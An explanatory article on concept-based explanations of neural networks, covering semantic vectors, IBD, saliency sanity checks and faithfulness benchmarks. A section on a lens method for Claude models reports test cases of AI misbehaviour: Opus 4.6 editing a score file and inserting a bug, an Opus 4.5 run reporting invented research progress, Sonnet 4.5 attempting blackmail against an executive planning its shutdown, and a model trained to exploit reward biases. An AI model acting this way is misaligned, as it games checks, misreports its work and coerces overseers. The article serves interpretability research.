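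The "spider" vector might contain part of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers' vectors. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model used the intermediate concept before it computed the answer.

A high rank still doesn't mean that the concept affected the output, just as an image classifier can encode a colour without using it. The researchers gave passages in Spanish and other languages to Sonnet 4.5. For the Spanish passage, "Spanish" ranked highly whether the task was to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage or detect a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named, and changed the author from Gabriel García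 Márquez to Victor Hugo. The swap had almost no effect on the other two tasks, where the model continued the passage in Spanish and still detected the French sentence.

The lens vectors also explain little of the variance in the activations. When Gurnee and colleagues approximated each activation vector as a sum of a few lens vectors (typically no more than 25) with non-negative weights, the sum never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions could explain. However, even a large unexplained share of the variance may account for only a small part of the decision. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a separate vector for each intermediate concept from differences of average activations. The part of this vector that lens vectors could express held only 10–15% of its variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared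 with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they prevented it from affecting the lens part.

A more serious limit is the lens's vocabulary, which has no single vector for a concept that takes two tokens, such as "prompt injection". The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together whether or not the model had connected them.

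Most of these results come from Anthropic's study of its own models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two collaborators tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He describes the results in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic commissioned. They reproduced the core findings, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of errors in the replication or the weaker model. In the two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris had closely related vectors. If so, a successful swap on such a question is weak evidence that the model used an intermediate step.

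### Readings from single transcripts

Developers can use the same vectors to investigate a single unexpected answer. In a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a tester gave the model fabricated search results about Anthropic. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a position inside the fabricated results and found "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison" near the top of its ranked list of words. This suggests that the model ignored the results because it had classified them as a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it retrieves.

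In one test of Opus 4.6 before its release, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file containing the scores instead. "Manipulation" ranked highly as the model entered the false values. In another test, it failed to find a software bug and decided to insert one. "Panic" appeared where it changed course, and "fake" appeared at the word "add" as it decided on the insertion. The readings are the only evidence in both cases. "Fake" could mean that the model was planning a deception, or simply that it had correctly classified the inserted bug as not genuine.

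The researchers intervened in a blackmail test in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, processed messages revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The lens gave "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the vectors for words associated with tests and fiction, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

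Nanda points out a weakness in this experiment. Removing the vectors also makes the model less likely to write words such as "test", and their absence could change what it writes next. But about 52 of the original runs never mentioned a test, and none of those involved blackmail, whereas we would expect about four to involve it at the rate seen after the intervention. So the missing words probably don't fully explain the result, although the runs without them may have differed in other ways.

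Searching a whole transcript will turn up some suspicious tokens by chance, which is rarely a problem with a single image. The top ten tokens at 25 layers for each of 1,000 positions make 250,000 entries. Comparing the results with those from ordinary prompts or a similar model helps. In another model trained to exploit reward-model biases, Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens even at the start of answers to unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without that training. Nanda expects many false positives and considers the lens more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

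It can also be unclear whom a concept refers to. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that the same directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. A high score for "desperation" while the model processes a story may therefore reflect only a character's desperation.

### An answer is many decisions

An image classifier usually makes one decision per picture, but a language model makes 200 decisions to write a 200-token answer, each based on the text so far. The first task is to choose which token to explain and which alternative to compare it with. This is easy if the answer is "yes" or "no". In a longer answer, the useful token to explain is often the first one where two plausible answers differ.

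One could instead explain the whole answer. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. An attribution method could divide each token's log-probability among concepts and add up the results for each concept. But many tokens mainly serve grammar or repeat earlier information, and their contributions could hide a concept that determined one crucial word.

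The position that matters may also come well before the chosen token. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit". When they suppressed both sets of features and added a feature for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. An analysis of the residual stream just before "rabbit" would show that the model was about to output the word, but not where the choice began.

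A concept map for text should therefore cover positions and layers, not just the words people expect to matter. Lindsey and colleagues often found important information at line breaks and punctuation marks. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model hadn't planned words in the others or because the learned features didn't capture the planning.

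Sometimes the model writes the earlier step in its answer. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position, except those for likely next tokens. This harmed performance on maths problems much less when Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its working than when it answered directly. If the model has written "42" as an intermediate result, it can use that token through attention when it computes later ones. Explaining the final number then requires tracing it back to the "42" and separately explaining why the model wrote "42".

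## Testing whether the explanation matches the computation

The contributions to the zebra score would add up to 10.3 even with random or misnamed vectors, so the exact sum is no evidence of faithfulness. Better evidence comes from four checks, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Compare the concept's vector with random vectors and with vectors trained on shuffled labels.
2. Report the residual.
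3. Repeat the explanation with new examples of the concept.
4. Intervene, by changing the activations or the picture and running the network again.

The early checks are cheap, and it makes little sense to intervene on a concept that fails them.

### Random vectors and the residual

Any direction accounts for some of a score. For a direction u of length 1, the projection score times the sensitivity is (u · a)(u · w). Averaged over all directions, this product equals the class score divided by the number of units. In the zebra example, that is 10.3 / 4, about 2.6 points, compared with 3 × 2.2 = 6.6 for stripes. With the 2,048 units of ResNet50's last layer, the average direction would account for 0.005 points of the same score. Almost any vector made from real pictures will account for more than that, even if it is inaccurate or badly named. Vectors trained on the concept's own pictures with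 shuffled labels are a harder comparison, because they point in directions along which those pictures differ.

It also helps to check whether the concept appears in the picture. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did this for post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which compute the class from scores on concept vectors. The most important concept for a picture was present in it only about 39% of the time. For an American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black. The contribution may still be accurate, since the network could have responded to whatever that vector detects, but people read the name, which is wrong for this picture.

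The residual shows how much of one score the dictionary leaves out. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* describes a related measure for a whole set of pictures, called the completeness score. To compute it, one trains a function to rebuild the activations from the projection scores alone, then runs the rest of the network on them. If accuracy is 80% with the original activations, 66% with the rebuilt ones and 10% from guessing, completeness is (66 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 0.8.

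A dictionary missing only one concept can have a completeness of zero. Suppose a network outputs 1 when an odd number of its binary inputs are 1, and each input is a fair coin flip. With one concept per input, completeness is 1. If we leave out one concept, completeness drops to 0, because the missing input reverses the answer half the time. High completeness is weaker evidence than low completeness, since with enough random directions the function could also rebuild the activations.

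### New examples of the same concept

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no main concept in common between their two explanations of "hockey arena", and they found similar differences for other classes. For "corn field", the main concepts from ADE20k were field, plant, sky and streetlight, while those from Pascal were tire, sky, dog, water and signboard. They suspect the contents of the collections are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k's.

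NetDissect, which names a single unit after the concept it best matches, also gave very different names to 60 of 123 units depending on the image collection. It labeled one unit "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

Even if two vectors both detect a concept well, they may not give the same explanation. For "rock", the ADE20k vector ranked pictures with rocks above pictures without them about 93% of the time on its own collection, and the Pascal vector did so 83% of the time on its own. Yet their cosine was −0.02, so the two vectors were almost at right angles, and removing one from an activation vector would hardly change the projection score on the other. An explanation using one vector could therefore include a contribution from the rocks in a picture while an explanation using the other did not. If two suitable collections exist, it is worth computing the explanation with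 each and reporting only the contributions that appear in both.

Directions found without labels need the same check. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, extracted concepts repeatedly from different subsets of 1,000 pictures and matched up the results. These are their figures for ResNet50, where lower is better in every column:

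| Method | Reconstruction error | Change between subsets | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clustering (K-means) | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Principal component analysis leaves the smallest error but produces by far the least stable concepts, so a small error does not remove the need to repeat the analysis and check that the concepts are stable.

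### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining the prediction "bedroom" by the concept "bed" suggests that the network detects a bed and infers the bedroom from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that this is doubtful if the network's features are better at identifying bedrooms than beds. They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from the features of a ResNet18 and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each label is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for the scene classes that these concepts usually explain. For a collection of bird pictures, the median was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

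In this comparison, IBD explained each of the ten scene classes with at least one main concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", which had a precision of 43.3%, all five main concepts had lower precision: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). The concepts for "water park" did much better, with roller coaster at 73.0% and hot tub at 59.1%.

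Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, and recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. I think this is too strict, because a network can combine weak signs of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub into a reliable sign of a bathroom. The comparison also favours the classes, since their scores come from a network trained to recognise them, while the concept detectors had to use features learned for another task. A concept detector's low score is still a good reason to distrust its vector, whether or not the network uses the concept.

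### Removing a direction

The usual intervention on a concept subtracts the part of the activation vector that lies along its semantic vector v, which has length 1:

a′ = a − (v · a)v

The projection score on v becomes zero, and everything at right angles to v stays the same. We then run the remaining layers on a′ and see how far the class score falls. For the zebra picture, with a = (3, 2, 4, 1) and w = (2.2, 1.6, 0, 0.5), the results are:

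| Removed | New activation vector | New score | Drop | IBD contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (0, 2, 4, 1) | 3.7 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Hooves | (0.96, −0.72, 4, 1) | 1.46 | 8.84 | 6.8 |
| Grass | (3, 2, 0, 1) | 10.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Stripes and hooves together | (0, 0, 4, 1) | 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

Removing stripes lowers the score by more than twice the amount attributed to stripes by IBD. The drops from removing stripes and hooves separately add up to 15.44, more than the whole score. The two vectors overlap, so removing stripes also lowers the projection score for hooves from 3.4 to 1.6, and removing hooves lowers the projection score for stripes from 3 to 0.96. Each drop therefore includes the effect of the part the two vectors share.

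For the last row, we removed the span of the two vectors, so the part they share counts only once. Here the drop equals the sum of the two IBD contributions. This holds for any picture when we remove all the concepts on IBD's list at once, because the rest of the class weights is perpendicular to them.

### Why 3.0, 3.3 and 6.6 can all be right

Stripes now have three different figures in the same picture: 3.0 from dividing the class weights, 3.3 from dividing the activations, and 6.6 from removing the direction. Each one is the answer to a different question:

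| Question | Change | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if the zebra class no longer had a stripes term in its weights? | w becomes (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0.5) | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| What if the picture lost its stripes component but kept its hooves component? | a becomes (1.5, 2, 4, 1) | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| What if the activations did not extend along the stripes direction at all? | a becomes (0, 2, 4, 1) | 3.7 | 6.6 |

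The figure of 6.6 measures how much of the score depends on the stripes direction, including activation that hooves also produce. Dividing the score among several concepts requires one of the smaller figures, because the larger ones count the overlap twice. An explanation is wrong if its number differs from the result of the intervention that the number describes. IBD's number describes a different intervention from the one that lowers the score by 6.6, so failing to predict that drop does not make IBD unfaithful.

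The test cannot fail when the last layer is linear, because all three drops follow from the definition of a dot product and would match even for a random vector. It becomes informative when later layers are nonlinear. Suppose again that a later layer caps the zebra score at 5.15. The sensitivity to stripes is then zero, which suggests that they don't matter, even though removing them lowers the score by 1.45, from 5.15 to 3.7.

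### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tests the ranking of all the concepts. We delete the most important concept first, then the next, and record the class score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly and its average over the steps is low. An insertion curve starts with all the concepts missing and adds them back in the same order, so a good ranking gives a high average.

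To keep overlapping vectors from interfering, we can write the activation vector as a sum of concept components, as in the second row of the table above, and set one component at a time to zero. Ordering the zebra's concepts by contribution then works much better than ordering them by projection score:

| Order | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
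| Hooves, stripes, grass (by contribution) | 10.3, 3.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5, 7.0, 10.3, 10.3 | 7.0 |
| Grass, hooves, stripes (by projection score) | 10.3, 10.3, 3.8, 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.5, 0.5, 7.0, 10.3 | 4.6 |

The curves depend only on the order of the contributions. Contributions of 100 for hooves and 1 for stripes would produce the same curves as the correct 6.5 and 3.3. When the last layer is linear, insertion adds no information beyond deletion, because the two scores at each step always add up to the same total, here 10.8.

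Fel and colleagues prove that, for concepts in the layer just before the class scores, gradient times input, integrated gradients and two methods that hide concepts all reach the best possible values on deletion, insertion and a third measure. A perfect result in that layer therefore doesn't show which of the four methods is better.

Where the methods differ, each paper's results favour the method it proposes. *CRAFT* (2022) used more than 100,000 pictures and found that Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from varying one concept, gave the best deletion and insertion curves. *FaCT* (2025) found that its own contributions made the class score fall faster than Sobol indices, especially in earlier layers. The two results may be compatible, because *CRAFT* uses a small dictionary for each class and *FaCT* uses a large one that all classes share. *FaCT*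 suggests that measures designed for small dictionaries may not scale well.

### Edited activations may resemble no real picture

Removing hooves gives the second unit an activation of −0.72, which no picture could produce because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Later layers have only received activations from real pictures, so their response to such a vector may reveal little about the original decision. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) warns that interventions easily create implausible network states unless researchers control them carefully. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* raises the same concern about masking concepts in the input.

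A less drastic edit reduces the concept to an ordinary level instead of zero. The average picture used earlier for centring had a stripes score of 1. Lowering the zebra's stripes score from 3 to 1 gives the activations (1, 2, 4, 1) and a class score of 5.9, a drop of 4.4. This estimates more realistically how much the zebra's unusually strong stripes added. One control is to move the activation vector by the same distance in several random directions. If those edits lower the class score just as much, the drop probably reflects general damage to the activations rather than the reduction in stripes.

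Damage to overlapping concepts is harder to avoid. Removing stripes and then hooves leaves the activations at (−0.96, 0.72, 4, 1). The second removal pushes the stripes score below zero, and the class score falls to −0.46. Removing hooves first gives −0.65, while removing both at once gives 0.5. When several concepts overlap, it is therefore better to remove them together and report the effect for the group.

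Intervening on a direction also does not show that its label is correct. Nicolson and colleagues found that their "red" vector pointed partly towards "triangle". Removing that vector could lower the score for "striped triangle" even if the network ignored colour.

### Changing the picture instead

Editing the picture avoids both problems, provided the edit changes only the concept. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* gives the example of a model that responds only to an animal's colour, in a collection where 90% of cats are white and 90% of dogs are black. If the model outputs 1 for white and 0 for black, its average output is 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for dogs, so a vector for "cat" could easily appear important. But replacing a white cat with an equally white dog leaves the output at 1, so "cat" has no effect on it.

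Pairs of real photographs that differ in only one concept are rare. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) creates such pairs by instructing an image-editing model to remove a concept, then measures how much the concept's importance changes. The editing model may also alter the lighting or background, so someone needs to inspect the edited pictures.

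Chormai and colleagues used a cruder edit to compare DRSA with other decompositions. Each method divided the explanation into four concept maps. At every step, the researchers removed the most relevant remaining patches in each map, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels and recorded the class score. The figures below, which use layer-wise relevance propagation, measure the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better:

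| Decomposition | ResNet18, scenes | VGG16, objects | NFNet-F0, objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided map | 3.60 | 5.97 | 3.75 |
| Random subspaces | 3.23 | 4.07 | 3.39 |
| IBD | 2.57 | – | – |
| NetDissect | – | 3.36 | – |
| DSA | 2.40 | 3.20 | 1.96 |
| DRSA | 2.16 | 2.81 | 1.96 |

DSA is a version of DRSA that chooses its subspaces using only the activations, not how the class score responds to them. DRSA did best or tied for best in all six settings, but the evidence that it outperforms IBD is weak. IBD was tested in only one setting, with seven scene classes, and the gap of 0.41 is about as large as the largest error bar there, ±0.40.

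Maps also score better on this test when they highlight different places. Even random subspaces improved on a single map, and with Shapley values on VGG16 they beat the named concepts of NetDissect (2.96 against 3.30, where lower is better). If a network recognised a wall from both its stone and its cracks, accurate maps for the two concepts would cover the same patches, so separating them would barely improve the score. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that DRSA separates parts of the image than that it identifies the network's different reasons for a decision.

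The "carton" case is more convincing because Chormai and colleagues changed a specific cue, the watermark that one of DRSA's subspaces had captured. Adding the watermark to pictures of similar objects lowered accuracy, which confirmed that it affects decisions.

To suppress the cue, the researchers subtracted the subspace's excess relevance, meaning the amount above its average for carton pictures, from the carton score. If the subspace's relevance in a picture is 5 and its average is 2, the carton score falls by 3. This restored 3.6 points of accuracy, more than doing the same with any of the other three subspaces. They compared the subspaces because lowering the carton score for any reason might have corrected some of the errors.

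Retraining the last layer on watermarked pictures restored 4.8 points, more than the subtraction did, but it requires making artificial examples and choosing what share of the pictures to watermark. The subtraction avoids both steps, although someone still has to look at example pictures to recognise which subspace responds to the watermark. It also corrects only the final score and leaves the activations unchanged, so it can't show what the network would have computed without the watermark subspace.

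### Texts with known concept effects

The strongest test compares an explanation of one input with the measured effect of changing a concept in that input. The BARS and BAM tests also have known answers, but mainly for whole classes. The most developed benchmarks for single inputs use text, which is easier to edit than a photograph.

Abraham and colleagues paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became better, worse or unmentioned while everything else stayed the same. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become a review with terrible lobster. Five other people checked each text, and 99% of the edits had the intended effect on the chosen aspect. The full collection contains 15,089 texts.

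The reference effect is the model's output for the edited review minus its output for the original. An explanation method has to estimate this difference without access to the edited review. For a BERT language model trained to predict star ratings, changing the food from bad to good raised the prediction by 1.90 stars on average, while human ratings rose by 1.84. The same change to service raised the prediction by 1.42 stars and human ratings by 0.98, so the model gave service more weight than people did.

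Most explanation methods, including sensitivity to a concept activation vector, did worse than a simple baseline. The baseline finds another review with the desired combination of aspects and uses the model's output for that review. However, the comparison was uneven because the baseline received the direction of the change and predicted labels for all four aspects, while the vector method received neither. A single sensitivity can't predict one effect for changing a review to say the food is bad and a different effect for removing any mention of food.

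Iterative nullspace projection also lacked that information, yet it tied with the baseline when Abraham and colleagues compared only the direction of the predicted effects. This method trains a linear classifier to detect the concept and removes the classifier's direction from the activations. It then repeats both steps on what is left, because a concept can remain detectable after one removal, as the two "rock" vectors suggest.

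*Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies the same idea to the reasons language models give for their answers. It removes or replaces a concept in a single question and estimates how much the answer changes. It reports each effect with a 90% interval, which would also be good practice when reporting contributions from semantic vectors.

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human editors with an explicit model of how the concepts influence one another. A program chooses values for at least eight concepts, such as age, education and work experience, and GPT-4o writes a text that expresses them. To create the edited version, the program changes one concept, updates any others that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again with the same fictional author and outline. The three collections contain job applications, descriptions of symptoms, and interviews with nurses about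 workplace violence.

Toker and colleagues measure both the size of the error and order-faithfulness, the share of comparisons in which a method correctly predicts which of two concept changes has the larger effect on a class's probability. The best method scored 0.74, compared with about 0.5 for random answers. It uses a network trained on the same task to find the most similar text with the desired concept value.

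LEACE, which removes all the information about a concept that a linear classifier could use, reached only 0.46, but the researchers tested it only on the symptom descriptions. They tested concept activation vectors only as global explanations, combined with Shapley values. In the two examples with listed results, these vectors identified just one of the three most influential concepts.

These results suggest that removing a direction is a poor way to predict what would happen if the input changed. Part of the mismatch may arise because the two procedures measure different effects. In the job applications, gender can influence education, so changing an applicant's gender may also change the degree mentioned in the text. The reference effect includes both changes. Removing a gender direction from the activations would leave the degree in place, so it could measure the direct effect correctly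 and still score badly.

The reference texts also affect which method performs better. On the restaurant reviews, earlier research found that asking a language model to rewrite the text gave better predictions than finding similar texts. On the new collections, finding similar texts did better, and rewriting had an order-faithfulness of 0.49. Toker and colleagues suggest that rewriting had an advantage on the reviews because language models are good at imitating human edits. Their own benchmark could favor finding similar texts, since these come from the same program and language model as the reference texts.

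## Choosing between semantic vectors and saliency maps

A saliency map requires only the network, the picture, a class and, for some methods, a baseline. An explanation with semantic vectors also requires choosing a layer and building a dictionary of vectors, which usually means collecting example pictures for every concept. In return, it gives an amount for each named property instead of highlighting places in the picture.

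| | Saliency map | Semantic vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Extra material | None, or a baseline | Examples of each concept, or a model that links words to pictures |
| Answer | Where the evidence is | Which named properties raised or lowered the score |
| Cannot separate | Properties in the same place | Concepts whose vectors overlap |
| Evidence without a name | Not visible | The residual, if the method computes one |

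For the topiary garden, IBD left 46% of the score unlabelled. A class activation map of the same picture looks more complete because it spreads the whole score over the picture, but a viewer who concludes from a bright hedge that the network responded to "hedge" can't tell how much of the score that guess covers. IBD's residual measures how much of the score remains unnamed, although the figure depends on the dictionary, and the named contributions are not unique when vectors overlap.

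The two kinds of explanation also miss different things. If a network relies on a watermark in the corner of a picture, a saliency map can highlight that corner even if nobody had thought of watermarks. A dictionary without a watermark vector will assign that part of the score to the residual or to a similar concept. A saliency map can't show whether a network recognises fire engines by their colour or their shape, but a good vector for red could.

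### Testing maps on networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that an edge detector, which uses no network at all, produces pictures very similar to the maps of some saliency methods. They proposed two tests:

- Replace the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and moving back layer by layer, and compare the map at each stage with the original.
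- Train a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change a lot in both tests. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did. Guided backpropagation maps stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights, and so did Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are made by multiplying guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps.

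Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when computed without the sign of each pixel's credit, but fell to zero almost immediately when the sign was included.

The three-unit example from the beginning shows how this can happen. With activations (3, 4, 0) and living-room weights (1, 2, −2), gradient times input gives credits of (3, 8, 0). With random weights of (−2, 1, 1), the credits become (−6, 4, 0). The first unit's credit is now negative and the largest in magnitude, but the third unit still gets none because its activation is zero. In the same way, the black pixels around a handwritten digit get no credit from any network, so the digit's shape appears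 in every map.

These tests can rule out a method for a particular purpose, but passing them doesn't show that a method is right. A program that used the weights as a seed to scatter dots at random would pass both. The result also depends on how the maps are compared. By one measure of structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, although Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing.

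Later work repeated the tests with more methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights, though the result depends on how one draws those weights. This supports integrated gradients but not guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradients. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that layer-wise relevance propagation still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of a VGG network had random weights. A modified version of the method removed much of that structure.

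Concept contributions have the same weakness. In IBD, a concept with a projection score of zero contributes nothing, whatever the weights are. If we replace the zebra class's weights with the random values (0.5, −1, 1.5, 0.2), IBD assigns 6.0 points to grass, 1.5 to stripes and −1.8 to the residual for the zebra picture, whose activations are (3, 2, 4, 1). These weights contain no information about zebras, yet the list looks reasonable because both concepts are in the picture. A concept explanation is therefore worth repeating with random weights in the last layer. If the same concepts still rank highest, their ranking reflects the picture more than the network.

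Some of Gu and Tresp's filtered maps start from guided backpropagation, which failed the tests, so they share its problem. Random weights would change these maps somewhat because the SeVec filter depends on the network's activations, but the fine detail that makes them attractive comes from guided backpropagation.

Concept methods that use integrated gradients also require a choice of baseline, and that choice changed some contrasts between networks by a factor of 12 or more. Schrouff and colleagues add that integrated gradients are highly sensitive to adversarial attacks, which alter a picture slightly to mislead the method. They leave open whether their concept-based version is equally sensitive.

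### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two functions, its credits are the sum of their credits. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties.

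"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" proves that some feature attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks. It applies to describing the model's behaviour near one input, identifying spurious features, and algorithmic recourse, which means finding out what someone could change to get a different outcome.

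An example with a single input x makes the problem easy to see. These three models all output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2:

| Model | Credit for x at x = 2 | Output at x = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat | 1 | 1 |
| Rises steadily by 0.5 per unit | 1 | 1.05 |
| Rises to 2 at x = 1, then falls by 1 per unit | 1 | 0.9 |

With a baseline of 0, completeness requires a credit of 1 in every case, because x is the only input that can receive it. The credit therefore can't show whether increasing x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Running the model once more at x = 2.1 shows which of these would happen. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that once the task is concrete, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods.

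The theorems are narrower than their title may suggest. They prove that these methods can fail, but not that they fail on every network and picture. They also don't cover methods that lack one of the two properties, such as the plain gradient, though this doesn't make those methods reliable. The credit of 1 is still a correct answer to a different question, which is how much the output has changed from its value at x = 0.

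The example also applies if x is a projection score for stripes and the three models are the later layers of a network. Schrouff and colleagues' ICS would be 1 in all three cases, so it couldn't show whether more stripes would raise the zebra score. This problem can't arise if the chosen layer feeds directly into a linear last layer, because the score changes at the same rate everywhere. This is another reason to prefer that layer when it represents the concept well.

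*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns a different problem, which arises when features are correlated. Suppose stripes and hooves always appear together in the training pictures. One network may learn to use only stripes and another only hooves, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking puts stripes first for one network and hooves first for the other. A ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong for at least one of them, unless it leaves the two concepts unranked. The paper's core proof starts from the existence of such alternative models and reaches a contradiction in four lines.

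Concept dictionaries contain many correlated pairs, so this is another reason not to generalise an explanation of one network to retrained versions of it.

### ConEx: a saliency map built from concepts

Elisha and colleagues presented ConEx in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. It combines concept vectors with a saliency method and needs no hand-labelled examples:

1. For each class, GPT-4o suggests visible attributes, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. A segmentation model then looks for these attributes in pictures of the class and outlines them. ConEx keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the pictures and covers enough of the object. For ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts.
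2. The vector for a concept is the mean activation of 100 regions that show it minus the mean activation of 100 regions that show other concepts. The method masks the rest of each picture at every layer, so the background hardly affects the vector.
3. Averaging the vector over positions leaves one number vₖ per unit. With Aₖ(p) as the activation of unit k at position p, the presence map is M(p) = ReLU(sum over k of vₖAₖ(p)), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
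4. Layer-wise relevance propagation assigns a relevance Rₖ(p) to each unit and position. The concept's importance map is M(p) × (sum over k of ReLU(vₖ)Rₖ(p)), so a position needs both presence and relevance to stand out.
5. To weight the concept, ConEx blanks out the region where M is above its mean and measures the relative fall in the class probability.
6. The final map is the weighted sum of the concepts' importance maps.

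If the probability of "hornbill" falls from 0.8 to 0.6 without the beak and to 0.76 without the feet, the weights are 0.25 and 0.05. The beak's map then counts five times as much as the map for the feet.

Using regions instead of whole pictures made the vectors more accurate. Averaged over three networks, the cosine between a vector and new examples of its concept was 0.68 with regions and 0.59 with whole pictures.

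Elisha and colleagues tested the final maps with pixel deletion and insertion. These tests work like the deletion and insertion curves for concepts, but they remove or add pixels in order of their importance on the map and average the class probability. A low deletion score and a high insertion score are better. These are some of the scores for ResNet50 on ImageNet:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
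|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 59.11 | 8.49 |
| Iterated integrated attributions | 58.03 | 9.53 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.81 | 12.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.12 | 11.54 |
| SHAP | 47.03 | 15.48 |

ConEx also came first on the other networks and image datasets, but usually by only about one point over the best saliency method. That lead is hard to interpret because the weights in step 5 come from blanking out regions and measuring the fall in probability. The deletion test does almost the same thing, so the weights already reflect much of what the test measures.

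A further experiment supports this concern. Replacing relevance propagation in ConEx with SHAP gave an insertion score of 56.99, compared with 47.54 for SHAP alone. With Grad-CAM, the score was 58.68, compared with 54.92 for Grad-CAM alone. Most of the performance therefore comes from the rest of the procedure, which includes the masking weights. The vectors make some difference, since replacing them with Visual-TCAV-style vectors lowered insertion from 59.21 to 56.98. A useful control would be to weight unnamed regions, such as superpixels, in the same way. If these did equally well, the improvement would have little to do with concepts.

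ConEx's weights also reflect the importance of image regions more than of specific properties. Blanking out a yellow beak removes its colour, shape and texture together, so the weight for "yellow beak" can't show whether the yellow mattered. Two concepts that cover the same region would get the same weight even if the network used only one of them. Unlike IBD, ConEx has no residual, so a reader can't see how much of the score its concepts leave unexplained.

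FunnyBirds is a better test because its interventions are cleaner. Its images are computer-generated birds with five parts (beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail), and the program can draw the same bird without one of them. Its correctness measure compares each part's importance on the map with the change in class score when that part is missing. ConEx scored 0.64, against 0.61 for Ablation-CAM, the best saliency method on this measure. A score of 0.5 means no relationship, and 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.28, so even ConEx's maps were a weak guide to which parts mattered most.

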